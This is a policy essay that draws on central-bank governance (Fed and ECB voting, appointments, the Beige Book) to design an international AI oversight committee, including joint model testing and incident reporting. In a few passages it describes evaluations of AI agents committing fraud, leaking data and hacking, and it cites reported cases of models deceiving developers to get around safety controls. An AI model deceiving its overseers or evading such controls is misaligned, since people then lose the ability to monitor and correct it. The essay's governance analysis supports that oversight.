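Supporters of publishing named votes want the public to be able to hold members to account. Without named votes, outsiders cannot check whether a governor follows the legal duty to consider the whole euro area. Secret votes also leave people to speculate about members' positions. ZEW Mannheim's *ECB Governing Council Continues to Signal Restrictive Stance* describes an AI-based score that rates members' public statements as hawkish or dovish, but such a score may be wrong about a member who votes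 differently in private.

Opponents worry that publication of votes would create the bias it is supposed to expose. A governor who votes against the home country's interests in secret can deny it, but one whose vote is public has to face an angry government and press, and may lose any chance of a second term. Eichler and Lähner's finding supports this worry, because the Reserve Bank presidents who leaned towards their districts before re-election were casting public votes, but it does not show that secret votes would have been less biased. *Dissent and Disagreement on the Fed's FOMC* considers whether more transparency could harm an independent central bank, and its answer for the Fed is "maybe".

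Publication might also make members less willing to change their minds, because accepting a better argument after taking a public position can look like surrender to other countries. Formal votes already understate disagreement considerably, since FOMC members by custom dissent only when they find the chair's proposal unacceptable. If voting became riskier, members might dissent even less, and the record would reveal less about them.

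Whether secret voting would protect members of an AI committee from pressure depends on whether their governments could still learn how they voted. If regional members represent governments, each government will know its own member's vote, because it will have given the instructions or can demand to be told. Secrecy would then hide the vote from the public and other states, but not from the government applying the pressure. If the members are independent experts, secrecy would protect them only if governments could not find out the vote some other way.

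The model body's shared votes are another reason to publish how members vote. The two states sitting out in a constituency need to know how their partner voted, and if the body told only those two, the vote would probably leak anyway.

The model body should therefore publish named votes, with a short written reason for each, soon after every decision. Reasons that contain trade secrets or details useful to an attacker could stay confidential. If its regional members turn out to be independent of their governments, delaying publication until each member's term ends would be a sensible compromise, but the partners would also have to wait to see the votes.

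### Home interests on an AI committee

The interests that could bias a vote on AI are larger and more concentrated than those central bankers face. A rate change affects thousands of companies in a district, while a decision on one model may affect a single company that the government considers vital to the nation. The table lists three such interests and the records that could reveal them.

| Home interest | How it might tilt a vote | Record that would reveal it |
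|---|---|---|
| A national champion | Approve the home company's requests and find fault with its rivals' | Named votes on each developer's cases, beside the staff's test results |
| Export income | Oppose stricter thresholds, or penalties that would cut sales | A yearly register of each state's income from chips, data centres and AI services, and of its shares in AI companies |
| Fear of dependence | Support publishing weights that the state could run itself, or spare a foreign supplier from penalties | Government contracts with AI developers |

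These interests can conflict. A state that relies on a foreign company's model in its hospitals might vote against penalizing that company, because it could lose the service. The same state might vote to publish a rival's weights so that it would have a model that no foreign government could switch off. Dividing members into host states and the rest would miss this, so the register should cover contracts as well as income.

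Regional votes would accumulate faster than at the Fed. The model body would make about 20 decisions a year with 15 regional votes on each, or 300 regional votes a year, compared with the 32 a year that Bobrov and colleagues had. But each vote would be less informative, because an AI committee would vote on standards, penalties and models that differ in many ways, while the FOMC votes on roughly the same question each time.

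A member that always favoured home companies would be hard to identify from its votes. Suppose a host state votes on 40 cases in five years, five of which involve its own developers. It approves all five, but only 21 of the other 35, or 60%. If it treated home cases like the others, it would still have about an 8% chance of approving all five, so this record could not prove bias. But if all five host states had the same record, the probability of 25 home approvals out of 25 by chance would be about three in a million. Publishing votes would therefore reveal a habit of favouring home companies shared by host states much sooner than it would reveal one biased member.

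Such a pattern would still not prove bias, because the home government may know its developers better or may have made them fix the worst problems before they applied. The staff's test results would show whether a member had accepted problems in a home company's system that the same member had refused to accept in a foreign one.

Later incidents would help even more. If the models that host states supported against the majority proved at least as safe as other approved models, the host states' votes were probably based on information. If those models caused more harm, the votes probably reflected bias. The committee could check only models it had approved, however, so it would learn much less about mistaken refusals.

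The same record should cover the six central members, who would also have home countries. The evidence on central bankers is divided. Meade and Sheets found the stronger regional pull among the governors in Washington, and Hayo and Méon's best scenario had Executive Board members favouring their own countries. Chappell and colleagues and ZEW, however, found a weaker pull at the centre. If the host states competed to place their nationals in those six posts, a committee that watched only its regional members could miss much of the problem.

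## Appointing regional members and protecting their independence

Reserve Bank presidents seem to lean further towards their districts when reappointment is near, so the rules for appointing and removing committee members probably affect how they vote. The Fed and the ECB try in different ways to limit politicians' influence over interest rates, and the American arrangements have been under heavy strain since 2025.

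### Four routes to a seat

| Official | Who chooses | Term | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed governor | US president, with Senate approval | 14 years | US president, for cause |
| Reserve Bank president | Six of the bank's nine local directors, with the approval of the Board in Washington | 5 years, renewable | The local directors, or the Board, which must state a cause in writing |
| ECB Executive Board member | Leaders of EU governments | 8 years, not renewable | EU Court of Justice, at the ECB's request |
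| Euro area national governor | Each country by its own procedure | At least 5 years | The home country, only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job |

The appointment of euro area governors looks the most political, since home governments usually have a large say in the choice. The EU treaties compensate by forbidding governors to seek or take instructions from any government, and forbidding governments to try to influence them. Once appointed, governors sit on the Governing Council in a personal capacity. The Federal Reserve Act has no such ban and relies instead on long terms, income that doesn't depend on Congress, and limits on dismissal.

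A ban on instructions is hard to enforce, because a private phone call may leave no record. The limit on dismissal is easier to enforce. It was tested in 2018, when Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his job during a bribery investigation. The governor and the ECB both sued, and a year later the EU Court of Justice annulled the bureau's order because Latvia had not given the court enough evidence of misconduct. The court did not decide whether Rimšēvičs was guilty.

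An AI committee could copy the euro area's rules, but it would have fewer independent institutions to draw on. Countries had to make their central banks independent before adopting the euro, whereas national AI institutes are often part of a ministry, as Britain's is. An institute head who reports to a minister cannot credibly promise to act independently of that minister.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

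In August 2025 President Trump announced the dismissal of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations that Cook committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board. Cook denies the allegations and argues that the real aim is to force interest rates down. The legal dispute was over the words "for cause", which mean that a president needs a reason to dismiss a governor, as they would not if governors served "at will".

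The Supreme Court sided with Cook by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor. The governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, and can stay in office while the case continues. The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would meet that threshold.

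On the same day, the court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026), the ruling effectively ends similar protections against dismissal at other independent agencies. The Fed is the exception, largely because the majority saw it as a successor to the first national banks, which also operated at a distance from the president.

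This threatens the independence of an American seat on an AI committee. The Congressional Research Service infers that the court may look for precedents from the founding era when it judges other agencies, and an AI regulator would struggle to find one. If the head of a US agency held the American seat, a president could probably dismiss that person over a vote the president disliked. A member employed by the international body would be harder to dismiss but could still face pressure from home.

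The White House has since tried again to remove Cook. Campbell (2026), in *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft*, notes that only one earlier president had completed a for-cause process of this kind. A committee of three Trump appointees is to recommend whether there is cause. Cook has declined to attend its 14 December hearing (EconoTimes, *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry*, 2026), and her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Officials have threatened to proceed without her.

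Even a successful dismissal might now gain the president little. Democrats won the Senate in November, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block any replacement they consider too close to the administration. The same principle could help protect members of an AI committee, since officials have less reason to dismiss someone when they don't control the replacement.

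### Whether the Board can remove the regional presidents

The court's ruling protects the seven governors, but the twelve Reserve Bank presidents depend on a different clause. Section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Board suspend or remove any Reserve Bank officer, "the cause of such removal to be forthwith communicated in writing". The Board has never used this power against a president, so no court has ruled on whether any stated cause would be enough. David Wilcox, a former research director at the Board, examines the clause in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have “For Cause” Protection?* (2026).

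Wilcox traces the wording to 1913. The original House bill allowed removal only for "incompetency, dereliction of duty, fraud, or deceit". The version the House passed added a hearing and required the approval of the US president. The Senate struck out all three protections but kept the word "cause". Elsewhere in the act Congress let employers dismiss people "at pleasure", so it knew how to write an at-will rule but did not do so here. Wilcox tentatively concludes that Congress may have left the presidents in an "ambiguous, unsatisfactory middle ground".

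The ambiguity matters because it could let a US president take over the FOMC by appointing governors who are willing to dismiss uncooperative Reserve Bank presidents. One governor's term expires every two years, so a president who serves two full terms can fill four of the seven seats about a year before leaving office, even if nobody resigns early. Those four governors would have only four of the FOMC's 12 votes, but if they could also replace the five voting Reserve Bank presidents with allies, they would control nine.

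Local directors nominate each replacement, and the Board can refuse their choice but cannot impose its own. The four governors might therefore end up with empty seats, or with frightened presidents rather than ones they had chosen. Either outcome would still be a serious loss. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said in April that removing presidents over their views on interest rates would be "the beginning of the end" of the Fed's ability to set policy independently.

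The Board can also refuse to reappoint presidents without cause. All twelve presidents' terms end together every five years, so one hostile majority could refuse them all at once. On 10 December 2025 the Board unanimously approved everyone who wanted another term. Ma (2025), in *The Fed just 'Trump-proofed' itself with a unanimous move*, treated the vote as a way to pre-empt a shake-up. The vote closed off that route until 2031 but left Section 11(f) unchanged. Three Trump appointees voted yes, including Stephen Miran, who had argued for the sharp rate cuts Trump wanted. Wilcox does not think the threat is imminent, but on this occasion the presidents' security depended as much on the governors' restraint as on the law.

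### How independent the regions should be

Kathryn Judge, whose work with Lev Menand favours regional voices in policy, is among those who think autonomous Reserve Banks help protect the Fed's independence. A president who wants lower rates has to persuade people whom the White House did not appoint. In a 2024 paper for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Dan Katz and Miran, who had not yet joined the Board, instead proposed giving elected state governors control of the Reserve Banks' boards and letting the US president dismiss Fed governors at will. This would give voters more say over powerful officials and still spread power, since the states rarely all elect the same party. But it would also make regional members answer to politicians who want cheap credit before an election.

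The current dispute concerns office functions. In *Update On Federal Reserve Bank Operations* (2026), the Fed governor Christopher Waller proposes that individual Reserve Banks run services such as computing, human resources and payments for all twelve. The presidents would keep their votes, research staff and supervision of local banks. Waller argues that deciding by consensus has often let one Reserve Bank block changes that the whole system needed.

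Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, replied in a letter that Congress had given each bank's president and directors control of its operations, so only Congress could take it away. Warren suspects that the plan is meant to please Trump. She also asked whether Waller had hinted that the Board might reject the budgets of banks that refused to take part. Williams (2026) reports in *House Republicans rally around regional Fed banks* that lawmakers of both parties have defended the regional banks.

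Waller's efficiency argument is good, since payroll has little to do with a member's judgement. But in May he also listed bank supervision among the jobs that belong in the districts. In October, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to group it into five new regions, each with its own head, and to change the presidents' oversight role, though regional staff would still do the work. A regional member can keep a vote while losing the staff and budget that make it well informed, so an AI committee's founding treaty should guarantee the staff and budget as well as the vote.

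### Capture by industry

Regulated companies, like politicians, might want to control a regional member. Each Reserve Bank has a board of nine directors. The commercial banks that belong to the Reserve Bank elect six of them, three who are usually bankers and three who represent the public. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appoints the other three. Until 2010, all nine helped choose the Reserve Bank's president, who oversees the supervision of those commercial banks.

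The 2008 financial crisis made it look bad for financial executives to sit on the boards of regional Feds. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was a director of the New York Fed when it helped finance JPMorgan's purchase of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Directors do not decide on such loans, but his dual role was hard to defend in public. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board, was also a director of Goldman Sachs. The rules allowed this until Goldman came under the Fed's supervision in September 2008. Friedman stayed under a waiver, bought more Goldman shares and resigned in 2009 after criticism.

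Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by taking the vote on Reserve Bank presidents away from the three banker directors. The change was modest, because banks still elect three of the six directors who now choose the president. Friedman's case shows a separate problem that would be common in AI. A company can become a frontier developer within months, turning a committee member's harmless investment into a conflict of interest.

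Capture would also be harder to avoid in AI than in banking. Universities, central banks and finance ministries train many people who understand banking, but few people outside a handful of companies have trained a frontier model. A committee that excluded everyone from those companies would have to trust much of what the developers told it, while one that included them would have members judging their former colleagues and perhaps their future employers.

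Critics of industry-funded AI regulators warn of "composition drift", in which a regulator's membership gradually comes to resemble the industry it regulates. Suppose one of the model body's six central members has worked for a developer, one seat falls vacant each year, and two of every three suitable candidates come from developers. After six years, about four of the six members would have an industry background. Each appointment might be the best one available, so preventing the drift would require a limit on how many members can have an industry background, not just rules about individual candidates.

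Funding adds to the risk, because a regulator that depends on developers' fees has reason to avoid upsetting them. So does a private overseer of the kind Ball proposes, if developers can take their business elsewhere. The model body should draw its budget from member states and use it to pay its members and their advisers. The states that pay most might then expect favours, but the 38 member states have differing interests.

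### Terms of office for the model body

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nomination | Each state ranks three candidates for its seat. At least 26 of the 38 states must agree on each central member, with no more than one from any state. |
| Veto | Four of the six central members can reject a state's candidate for incompetence or a conflict of interest, with written reasons and a right of appeal. |
| Term | Six years, once only, with about a sixth of the seats changing each year |
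| Removal | Only an outside tribunal, for serious misconduct or incapacity, after notice and a hearing |
| Conflicts | No pay or shares from AI, chip or cloud companies, no votes on a former employer for three years, and no such job for two years after leaving. At most two central members may have worked in the industry in the past five years. |
| Security clearance | One vetting process for everyone. A state that objects to a member must convince the tribunal. |

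All members would sit in a personal capacity, and a ban like the EU's would prevent governments from instructing them. Governments may dislike this rule more than any other. A minister who has to enforce a painful decision at home will want a say in it, and diplomats can strike bargains that independent experts cannot. Members who openly spoke for their governments would at least be honest about whom they represented. But under rotation, one state's member votes on behalf of three states, and the other two have more reason to trust a member who cannot take instructions from their own government.

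When states nominate candidates, a government can put forward three loyalists. Small countries might not have three qualified people, though they could nominate foreigners, much as Britain hired Mark Carney, a Canadian, to run the Bank of England. For the central seats, any 13 states could block a candidate. Outgoing members would have to stay until a successor was ready, so a bloc that likes an incumbent would have a reason to keep blocking replacements.

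A central veto could be abused, as people feared at the Federal Reserve in 2025, when the Board could have refused to reappoint Reserve Bank presidents without giving a reason. Requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal would help, though "incompetence" can be interpreted broadly, and a government whose candidate was rejected would probably call the decision political. Without a veto, however, a state could appoint a developer's lobbyist.

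The single term removes the pressure of seeking reappointment. It also weakens the argument for keeping votes secret, so the model body can publish named votes promptly. However, the body loses experienced members, and six years is long enough in AI that a member chosen for expertise in today's models might know little about those on the agenda near the end of the term. New governments would also inherit their predecessors' choices. Staggered terms are easier to defend, because a bloc that won every central appointment would still need four years to gain a majority of the six.

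The removal rule borrows from the Cook ruling and the Latvian case, and like them it is slow, so a member suspected of selling secrets could stay in office for a year. The tribunal's president should therefore be able to cut off access to confidential material within a day, even though the member would then be voting on incomplete evidence. Governments can also force people out without formally removing them, for instance by threatening prosecution. If a member left early, the state's votes should lapse for a year unless the tribunal found that the departure was voluntary. This would sometimes penalise an innocent state, perhaps because the member left over an illness that the family wanted to keep private.

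Strict conflict rules would turn away some of the best candidates. Shares in a private developer can be hard to sell, and a blind trust doesn't remove the conflict if the member knows which shares went into it. Few researchers would accept an unpaid two-year ban from working in their field, so the body would have to pay them during it, possibly at embarrassingly high salaries. The cap on industry backgrounds could exclude the only person who understands a new training method. People excluded by these rules could still advise the committee without a vote, though a committee that depends on advisers may end up following them.

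Host states are more likely to reject the clause on security clearance than any other. If each government cleared its own members, it could get around the removal rule by withdrawing a member's clearance. If the host states cleared everyone, they could choose who oversees them. Countries under IAEA inspection may already refuse particular inspectors, which is an awkward precedent. A common vetting process would avoid both problems in principle, but intelligence services are unlikely to share details of a model's most dangerous abilities on the basis of another body's background check. The model body might have to let members read such material only at secure sites in the host state, which would leave the host in control of what they saw.

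## Collecting local data

Regional members with secure jobs still need local information to bring to the committee. The model body would need a local data feed, meaning information that regional offices or national institutes regularly gather and send to the committee. The Fed has had a written feed since 1970, which it now publishes as the Beige Book, and economists have tested how much it adds to official statistics.

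### How the Fed makes the Beige Book

The Beige Book describes business conditions in each of the twelve Fed districts. It comes out eight times a year, about two weeks before each FOMC meeting. According to the San Francisco Fed's *What is the Beige Book, and what role does it play* (2003), each Reserve Bank starts work on an edition about six weeks before the meeting by preparing questions for its contacts.

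Each Reserve Bank's contacts are its own directors, along with businesses, community organisations, economists and market experts. The Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026) explains that the Reserve Banks try to assemble a diverse group rather than choosing contacts at random. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, called the Beige Book an "ask your uncle" survey.

The questions also differ by district. Every Reserve Bank covers jobs and prices, but the Kansas City Fed's *What is the Beige Book?* lists energy and agriculture among its nine topics because those industries matter there. Economists at each Reserve Bank then write a report of a few pages, and the Reserve Banks take turns condensing the twelve reports into a national summary.

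One Reserve Bank summarizes the district reports without using a formula to combine them. The Minneapolis Fed wrote the summary published on 2 September 2026, using information collected by 24 August. It counted ten districts with "slight to moderate" growth and two with no change. Much of the detail appears only in the district reports. According to Boston's report, for example, shops on Cape Cod sold less over the summer because hot weather kept visitors on the beach and lodging costs left them with less to spend.

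Before 1970, the Reserve Banks presented this kind of information orally at FOMC meetings, and until 1983 the written version was confidential. When the Fed began publishing the written version, it removed details about specific companies and individuals, according to TIME.

### What the Beige Book adds

Several recent studies turned the text into numbers. Researchers used a language model to label each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and then calculated a score between −1 and +1:

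sentiment = (positive sentences − negative sentences) / (positive sentences + negative sentences)

The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* tested whether the score could have revealed recessions as they happened. Its economists estimated the risk of recession at the end of 1984 using only the editions available by then, and repeated this with each new edition up to September 2025. A simple average of the twelve districts' scores did best. Given one random month in a recession and one outside it, this method would rate the recession month as riskier 96% of the time. The national summary alone did worst of the five methods.

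That success is based on only four recessions, and the method has done badly since 2021. It signalled recessions in November 2022, autumn 2023 and April 2025, but none came. The Cleveland Fed suggests that contacts' mood has become less closely tied to the state of the economy. Before 2021, economic growth and inflation helped explain the score, but since then neither has had a detectable effect on it.

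Investors already watch other warning signs of recession, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Boston Fed's *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* measures what the reports add to these, using editions from 1970 to 2025. For recessions within three months, a model that included the reports predicted the 1990 recession, which the financial indicators alone missed, and gave fewer false alarms in 2022 and 2023. For recessions within a year, the reports still reduced false alarms but made the model late to predict the recession that began in 2007. The Boston Fed also found that only the district reports helped, and thinks the national summary leaves out too much.

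Economists at the Board in Washington studied economic growth instead, using data from 159 quarters between 1980 and 2019 (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026, *Do Anecdotes Matter?*). A one-point rise in the score went with growth 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points higher (at an annual rate) in the same quarter, even after they allowed for the tone of the news and professional forecasts. With those two measures included, the effect on the following quarter's growth was too small to detect.

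The Beige Book therefore seems to be most useful as an early reading of the present, before official figures arrive. An AI committee could use regional reports in the same way, and its members should receive the reports themselves as well as a summary. But none of these studies tested whether the Beige Book helped the FOMC set better interest rates, although Bobrov and colleagues cite anecdotes of presidents drawing on district conditions. Reports about AI would also be much harder to check for accuracy than the Beige Book, which the studies could test against recessions because economists eventually agree on when those happened.

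### Common definitions in the euro area

The EU adopted its basic rules for measuring inflation in 1995, more than three years before the euro and its common interest rate existed. Governments had to show low inflation to join the euro, so each had an incentive to choose a flattering measure. National statistical offices collect prices under EU rules, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines them into a single index that gives more weight to countries whose households spend more.

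The EU's Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices has left out most of the cost of owning a home, a large item in many household budgets, partly because statisticians found it hard to agree on how to measure it. In 2021, the ECB recommended adding it.

Shared definitions also fail if a government misapplies them. In spring 2009 Greece told Eurostat to expect a budget deficit of 3.7% of GDP that year. In October a new government raised the figure to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%. The EU then gave Eurostat stronger powers to inspect national accounts. An AI body would need similar powers from the start, because it may not survive a scandal of that size.

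Since 2003, national central banks in the euro area have surveyed commercial banks about lending every quarter, using the same questions. The answers are opinions, as in the Beige Book, but the ECB can compare them across countries.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent of the Reserve Banks' research staff is a group of government institutes that test AI models. Ten of them, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, belong to an international network. They have published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after the third.

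| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | General abilities of Meta's Llama 3.1, partly in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Early 2025 | Whether two models refused harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia in one language each |
| Mid-2025 | Whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, would commit fraud, leak private data or solve hacking puzzles | Singapore for fraud and leaks; the United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking; variations by France and South Korea |

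The exercises were mainly about how to test, so the differences between testers are more useful here than the models' scores. In the first exercise, the three institutes recorded the choices each had made, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the account. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

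*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three institutes agreed on one basic set-up for the hacking tests and then varied one setting at a time. More randomness made one model perform worse but did not affect the other. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference to either.

Chance also affected the results. Each model attempted every hacking puzzle ten times, and in one set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others. Two institutes using identical methods could therefore report different results if each gave the model only one attempt at each puzzle. The fraud and leak tests used one run of 156 tasks per language. If those tasks are treated as a random sample, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

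The institutes also disagreed about what counted as safe. Two AI models judged the fraud and leak tests, and they disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance because it was unclear whether a task was harmful. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps in the earlier test of ordinary chat, the largest being 18.9%, in Japanese.

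Some institutes took part in the exercises without running tests. Adan and colleagues classified every institute's role and found that the institutes in charge of each exercise also ran the models and built the tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. The records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the three exercises, but they do not show whether either country wanted to run one. Automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participating institute get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Without that, a regional office could notice that a score looked wrong but could not check it.

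The institutes' methods are becoming more alike. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the guidance concerns using comparable settings and scoring, which should make the institutes' results easier to compare but could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

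### How much each extra report adds

Suppose n institutes each estimate how often a model gives dangerous help. Their estimates are equally good, so each has the same error variance, which is the average squared error once any constant bias is removed. The correlation between any two institutes' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If the committee averages the estimates, then:

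error variance of the average = error variance of one report × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The formula comes from adding up the institutes' errors. The variance of the sum has n terms for the individual institutes and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, and each pair term is r times as large as an individual term. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. The table shows this variance as a share of the error variance of one report.

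| Number of institutes | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 38 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

Averaging twelve institutes' reports removes 92% of the error variance if their errors are unrelated, but only 46% if the errors correlate at 0.5. Adding 26 more institutes at that correlation barely helps, because the share of variance that remains can never fall below the correlation. Three institutes whose errors are nearly unrelated do better than 38 whose errors correlate at 0.5.

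Nobody seems to have measured r for AI institutes, but it is probably high if they all run the same tests on the same model and use the same AI judge. The Beige Book has a similar weakness. In April 2025 sentiment fell sharply in all twelve districts after the US government announced new tariffs, so the committee's twelve reports were largely reactions to one piece of news.

Institutes could reduce r by using different tests, but then they could not tell whether the model or the tests caused differences in their results. The hacking exercise suggests a compromise in which each institute would run a small common set of tests, to measure how much the testers themselves differ, and spend most of its time on its own tests, especially in local languages.

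Averages can also hide local failures. This matters less to the FOMC, which needs roughly an average to set a single interest rate. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 95% of the time in eleven languages and 40% of the time in a twelfth. The average is about 90%, which looks acceptable, but anyone who can use the twelfth language can get dangerous help. When assessing safety, the committee should usually look at the worst result.

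Judging a model by the worst result from any institute produces more false alarms. If each of twelve institutes has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a safe model dangerous, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 46% chance that at least one will do so. Having a second institute repeat each alarming test would cut this to about 3%, if it used its own tools and judges.

### Pooling reports of rare incidents

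Some dangers appear only after release, so the committee would also need incident reports. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code accompanying the law sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither law creates a worldwide pool of reports.

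In September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called at a UN Security Council meeting for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for better reporting this autumn. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went further and suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what their agents did. An autonomous AI agent had been involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face in July.

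At the Bridgetown summit in November, Guterres asked for more openness about both near misses and serious incidents, and for a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). allAfrica reports that he hoped the summit would help every country test AI in local conditions. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, which could let institutes with little computing power of their own run more tests.

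The case for pooling reports is strongest when incidents are rare. Suppose six serious incidents happen in a year, each equally likely to occur in any of the model body's 38 states. The chance that a particular state sees none is (37/38)⁶, or 85%. It has a 14% chance of seeing exactly one and about a 1% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum needed to notice a pattern. A constituency of three states that shared its reports would have a 7.5% chance of seeing at least two. If every state reported to the committee, it would see all six.

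Near misses would provide more data. If there were ten for every serious incident, the pool would receive 60 a year, but any one state would still have only a 47% chance of recording two or more.

### How the reports could mislead

States may count different things, so the same event could appear in one set of figures but not another. Under the EU's law, a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or damage to property. California also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt. The joint tests had a similar problem. Vij and colleagues' Canadian partners pointed out that a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, although it lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain.

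Many incidents will go unreported, because companies fear lawsuits and officials fear embarrassment. Pooling can still work if some reports are missing. If each of the six incidents had a 50% chance of reaching the committee, the committee would learn of at least two in 89% of years. At 30%, that falls to 58%. To encourage reporting in US aviation, NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collects reports of near misses and removes the names. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. A similar promise to AI developers would be harder to defend after a fatal incident, so it should cover only near misses.

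Deliberate gaps in reporting would do more damage than random ones. A host state might report foreign developers' failures but not those of its own developers. A state that wanted stricter thresholds might report every minor fault. Central staff could compare reports about the same model from different states, since a failure that the developer's home government ignores may also show up abroad. They should not rank states or developers by the number of reports, because the states that report most carefully would look the most dangerous and would soon report less.

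Reports could also leak. A good description of a near miss may tell an attacker how to repeat it. If 200 people could read the full reports and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%. Test questions need protection too, because a developer could train a model on them, by accident or on purpose. UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal to publish the purpose and methods of each evaluation but withhold details that would help someone build weapons or get around safeguards. The founders would have to settle access to developers' secrets separately with host states.

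### A common reporting form

A common form would make reports from 38 states comparable and help central staff notice when several reports describe the same event. It would also make it harder for governments to choose flattering definitions. If the form were short, states with few staff could fill it in.

But a fixed form can record only what its designers thought of. The district reports are more useful than the national summary partly because they keep local detail. A common definition can leave out something important for decades, as the euro area's inflation index did. Whoever writes the form also decides what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues found that in the joint tests, the institutes in charge mostly made this decision, even when others contributed tasks.

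The model body could avoid most of these problems by standardising the facts of an incident and leaving the explanation open.

| Part of the form | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Model and version, date, country, language, type of harm, and whether the harm happened or nearly did | The public |
| Free text | What happened, what local staff think caused it, and anything the fixed fields miss | All 38 states, with companies' customers unnamed |
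| Sealed annex | Prompts, logs and other details that would help an attacker | Central staff and vetted members |

States would send the fixed fields within three days and the rest within a month, because a longer first deadline would delay warnings and a shorter one would produce more errors. Regional offices would also write a short report before each of the eight yearly meetings, answering the same five or six questions, with space for anything else they had noticed. The committee should review the fields every year, and any constituency should be able to propose a new one.

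The form does not require a treaty. The ten institutes already in the network could try it among themselves and find out which definitions they disagree on, much as the EU agreed on how to measure inflation before it had a common interest rate.

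## Choosing the majority and the default

Once it is settled who votes, a committee needs a rule for how many votes make a decision and a default rule for what happens if it decides nothing by its deadline. In the model body, the default can matter more than the majority required.

### Six ways to decide

| Rule | What a decision needs | A body that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes cast | The Governing Council, when it holds a formal vote on interest rates |
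| Supermajority | A larger share, such as two-thirds | The US Senate, to approve a treaty |
| Consensus | No member objects strongly enough to force a vote | The Governing Council, for most decisions |
| Weighted voting | Enough votes, when some count for more than others | The IMF |
| Double majority | A majority in each of two groups | The Montreal Protocol fund |
| Veto | No objection from any member who holds one | The UN Security Council |

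The ECB's Governing Council usually decides by consensus, in the sense that the minority stops objecting. Wim Duisenberg, the ECB's first president, said in a 1999 interview quoted by Badinger and Nitsch that once a very large majority was moving in one direction, nobody asked for a vote, though a vote might not have been unanimous. When consensus fails, the Council decides by simple majority, as Baez Seara and Deyanova explain, and the president breaks ties.

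On the ECB's shareholder matters, where votes are weighted by paid-up capital, some decisions need two-thirds of the capital and half of the shareholders.

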